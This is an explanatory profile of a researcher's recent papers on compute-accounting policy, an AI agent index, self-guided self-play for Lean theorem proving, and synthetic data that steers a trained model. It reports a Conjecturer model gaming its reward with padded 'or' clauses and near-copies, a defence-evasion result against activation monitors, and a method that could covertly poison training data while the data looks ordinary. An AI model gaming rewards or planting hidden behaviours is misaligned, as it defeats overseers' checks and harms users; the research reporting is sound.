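Bailey's main focus, according to their Future of Life Institute profile, is making AI models more robust through new training algorithms and a better theoretical understanding of how models fail. A first-author paper on this topic, which ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2026, showed that defences that read a model's internal activations can fail against a determined attacker.

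Three of Bailey's other recent papers are about AI policy. Two more, from April 2026, are about training, one on models that set problems for themselves and one on synthetic data. These two seem to be Bailey's latest papers, since they are the newest entries in a May 2026 copy of Bailey's bibliography on CSAuthors.

### Policy papers

Some laws place extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of money or computing power to build a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model is highly capable if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Such rules work only if all developers count the same way, and developers have an incentive to count as little as possible. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for how to count.

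The first is to count everything the developer spent to produce the final system. This matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The new model looks cheap if the developer leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers.

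Another principle exempts work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse images out of training data, so that the rules don't discourage it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors can check, because work labelled as safety may also make a model more capable. A third is to limit cost and computing power separately. A developer could get around a cost limit alone by using machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing, or a computing limit alone by paying people to write the data.

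The principles would also exempt free, openly available resources, so a developer who starts from a powerful open model could end up with a powerful system and very little to declare. Casper and colleagues mention a possible fix from a failed California bill, which would have set a second threshold for further work on a model that had already passed the first, but they leave the question to regulators.

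Bailey also worked on both editions of a public database of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 agents. Developers had published documentation for 70% of them, but a formal safety policy for only 19.4% and the results of outside safety tests for 9%. Bailey was one of six authors who contributed equally to the next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used agents in more depth and lists no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the team changed both the selection and the questions. A blank entry means only that the team found no public information, so the developer may still have run tests.

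### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey's largest recent project is *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the April 2026 paper on which they are first author. It concerns reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. RL struggles with very hard problems because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward and so learns nothing from it.

Self-play is a possible way around this. One model sets problems, another solves them, and both learn from the results. If the new problems are somewhat easier than the hard ones, the solver can gradually learn to solve those too. In principle this could continue indefinitely, but in practice the gains level off. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the model that sets the problems, which over a long training run learns to earn rewards without writing useful problems.

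They studied this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, so a model gets no credit for a proof that merely looks right. Bailey and colleagues used one language model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, in three roles:

- The Solver tries to prove the target problems, and also the new problems that the Conjecturer writes.
- The Conjecturer receives a target that the Solver has not yet solved and writes a related but simpler theorem, without a proof.
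- The Guide receives the target and the new theorem, and scores how relevant and how cleanly stated the new theorem is.

In each round, the Conjecturer writes one theorem for every unsolved target. The Solver makes several attempts at each problem, and Lean checks them. The Solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, so that training doesn't focus on problems it can already solve reliably. The Conjecturer trains on a separate reward, while the Guide stays fixed. The method assumes that a model can recognise a useful intermediate theorem even when it can't yet solve the target problem.

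### The Conjecturer's reward

The reward for each new theorem multiplies a difficulty score by the Guide's score:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the Solver proves a theorem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the theorem's difficulty score is $1 - s$. A theorem that the Solver never proves scores 0 instead, since it may be false or far too hard. Theorems among the easiest 30% of the batch also score 0.

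Suppose the Solver proves a theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, and the theorem is not among the easiest 30%. Then $s = 0.25$ and the difficulty score is 0.75. Take 0.8 as a round figure for the Guide's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6.$$

An equally difficult theorem with a Guide score of 0.1 would receive a reward of only 0.075. The algorithm then normalises the rewards so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If rewards in the batch ranged from 0 to 0.8, the reward of 0.6 would become 0.75.

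The Guide works from a written marking scheme. It gives the theorem 0 to 5 for relevance to the target, 0 to 4 for the complexity of its conclusion, and 1 for redundancy if it contains assumptions that the proof doesn't need. These combine as

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. The maximum is 8 points rather than 1, but the choice of scale makes no difference after normalisation.

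Under this formula, a tidy theorem irrelevant to the target can still earn 3 points, as can an exact copy of the target. The difficulty score helps. A copy earns nothing when the Solver fails on it, which will usually happen if the Solver has never solved the original problem. A trivial theorem will usually be among the easiest 30%.

### Why the Conjecturer drifts

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer gets the most reward from theorems that the Solver can prove only occasionally. An easy way to write such theorems is to add clauses, as in the conclusion "$n$ is even, or $n^2 > 50$, or 3 divides $n + 1$". This is true if any one part is true, but the Solver has to work out which part it can prove and then handle the other clauses in Lean. The Solver may fail often enough to give the Conjecturer a good difficulty score, while learning little that helps with the target.

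When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the share of the Conjecturer's theorems with an "or" in the conclusion climbed towards 100% after about 4 million generations (a generation is one output from a model). Less than 10% of the target problems had this form. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Conjecturer produced many more theorems that the Solver could prove, so the Solver had more to train on but solved fewer of the targets. With the Guide in place, the new theorems stayed close to the targets in length and form.

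### What the tests found

The team started with a large public collection of Lean problems and removed those that existing models found easy or could show to be false, as well as some that another model judged unprovable. This left 3,323 targets. Their main measure was the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the Solver had proved at least once at any point in training. To estimate where this rate would end up if training continued, they fitted a curve:

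$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of generations, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the value of $C$ at which the rate has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling. The estimated ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 67.1%, which the team reports as 7% higher than for the best RL method without self-play. Self-Guided Self-Play's actual solve rate passed that method's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

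After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. However, the small model had been practising on these same problems, and it took 6.3 million generations, about 1,900 per target, to overtake the large one. It might well do worse than the large model on problems neither had seen.

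The RL method never solved 1,346 of the targets, and Self-Guided Self-Play solved nearly 10% of those. This is better evidence that the new problems work as stepping stones, although the comparison somewhat favors self-play, which had 8 million generations while RL had 4 million. It also includes only problems that one RL run failed on, so that run necessarily scores zero, and a second run would probably have solved a few of them by luck.

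The Guide's share of the gain is less clear. Without the Guide, the estimated ceiling was 65.5%, only 1.6 points lower. That gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, since the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1% when the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The stronger evidence for the Guide is that the version with it had solved more targets at every point in training, a comparison that doesn't depend on the curve.

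Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more than adding the Guide. Without either, the system did no better than ordinary RL, and adding the target alone brought the estimated ceiling to 65.5%. The Guide might matter more in longer runs, since the drift appeared only after millions of generations.

Leaving the Conjecturer untrained is a simpler way to prevent drift. This beat ordinary RL but did worse than either trained version, because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem a fixed Conjecturer writes, and few useful ones remained.

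Self-play can also fail because of the Solver. When the team trained the Solver with CISPO, an RL method that scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem, its outputs lost their variety, and it began to solve most problems either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the estimated ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play.

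### Limits of the method

All of these experiments used formal mathematics and one size of model. Lean makes self-play unusually easy because the Conjecturer only has to write a statement, and Lean checks the proofs. For programming problems, the Conjecturer would also have to write tests, and for robot control it would have to supply a simulated world and a way to score success. Bailey and colleagues suggest that imperfect checking may be good enough, as it often is for people, but they did not test this.

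The Guide's marking scheme is also written by hand and specifically penalises long chains of "or" clauses, so a Conjecturer that drifted in some other direction might not be penalised. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that learns during training, perhaps by tracking which new theorems came shortly before the Solver solved a target problem.

The 67.1% ceiling is an extrapolation, which the team treats as a supplement to the measured results. The highest possible score is unknown because the filters may have missed some false statements, which no model could prove.

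### Later work on the same problem

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, June 2026) mathematically analyses the drift in earlier systems, including the one by Dong and Ma, two of Bailey's co-authors. Chen and Li treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any model of a given type would find them about equally hard. A Conjecturer moves from a theorem to one of its neighbours. If the network is well enough connected, the number of theorems the Solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds, even when the Conjecturer moves at random.

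That guarantee is limited, because the theorems could all be minor variations on one another, such as ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of something the Solver can already prove. For example, a Solver that can prove three theorems from each of two clusters has more within reach than one that can prove six from a single cluster. Chen and Li propose a Conjecturer designed to spread its theorems across clusters. Bailey's Guide evaluates each theorem separately, so it can't directly detect when a whole batch repeats the same idea.

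In September, *CompassPlay* (2026) reused Bailey's 3,323 problems and adapted the training code. It addresses a weakness in the difficulty score, since two equally hard theorems may not be equally useful to practise on. The new reward is high when a proof of the new theorem would push the Solver's parameters in a similar direction to a proof of a target the Solver has already solved.

The Conjecturer learned a shortcut here too, copying the solved target it was given. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies of that target. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. The corrected version solved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for a reward based on difficulty alone, but with one run of each, the difference could easily be chance. The difference in computing was larger, as the new reward matched the other's final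 total with 40% less processor time.

These shortcuts are probably a general feature of self-play. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, describes research that found that collapse is the default when developers fail to control which problems enter training, or when the reward is no longer tied to reality. Lean ties the Solver's reward to real proofs, but it can't check whether a theorem was worth proving.

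### Synthetic training data

The other April paper asks how precisely someone can control a model through the text it trains on. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained one model to write data that would give a second model a chosen property. Bailey is fourth of the eight authors, and Hashimoto, one of Bailey's advisers, is the last. The property can be anything that the researchers can express as a smooth mathematical function of the second model's parameters. Training a fresh model to test every candidate dataset would cost far too much, so the method works out how much each individual text contributed. If $\Phi$ measures the property after training and $w_i$ is the weight given to text $i$ during training, the reward for writing that text is

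$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1},$$

which is positive if giving the text slightly more weight would have brought the second model closer to the goal.

In one demonstration, the team had a Llama model paraphrase Wikipedia articles and then trained GPT-2 on 98,304 of the paraphrases. They coloured each parameter in a 21 by 21 square of GPT-2's final layer according to whether training had raised or lowered it, and the colours formed a QR code that a phone could scan. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. In a smaller version that drew the number 67, the paraphrases still looked like ordinary Wikipedia text, so someone inspecting the data would have had little reason to suspect anything.

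Thrush and colleagues point out that developers could use the method to give models desirable abilities, and that attackers could use it to poison training data with hidden biases or behaviours. The risk of poisoning connects the work to Bailey's interest in robustness. Poisoned data would change the model itself before anyone used it, unlike an image hijack, which controls a model while someone is using it.

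A QR code in the parameters is harmless, however, and changing a model's behaviour may be harder. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026) applied the method to behaviours such as a preference for academia, without telling the model that wrote the data what the goal was. In early experiments, data from two trained generators scored 0.156 and 0.095 for how strongly the behaviour came through, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for untrained ones. The improvement appeared when the generator rewrote answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but not when it used two other collections of text.
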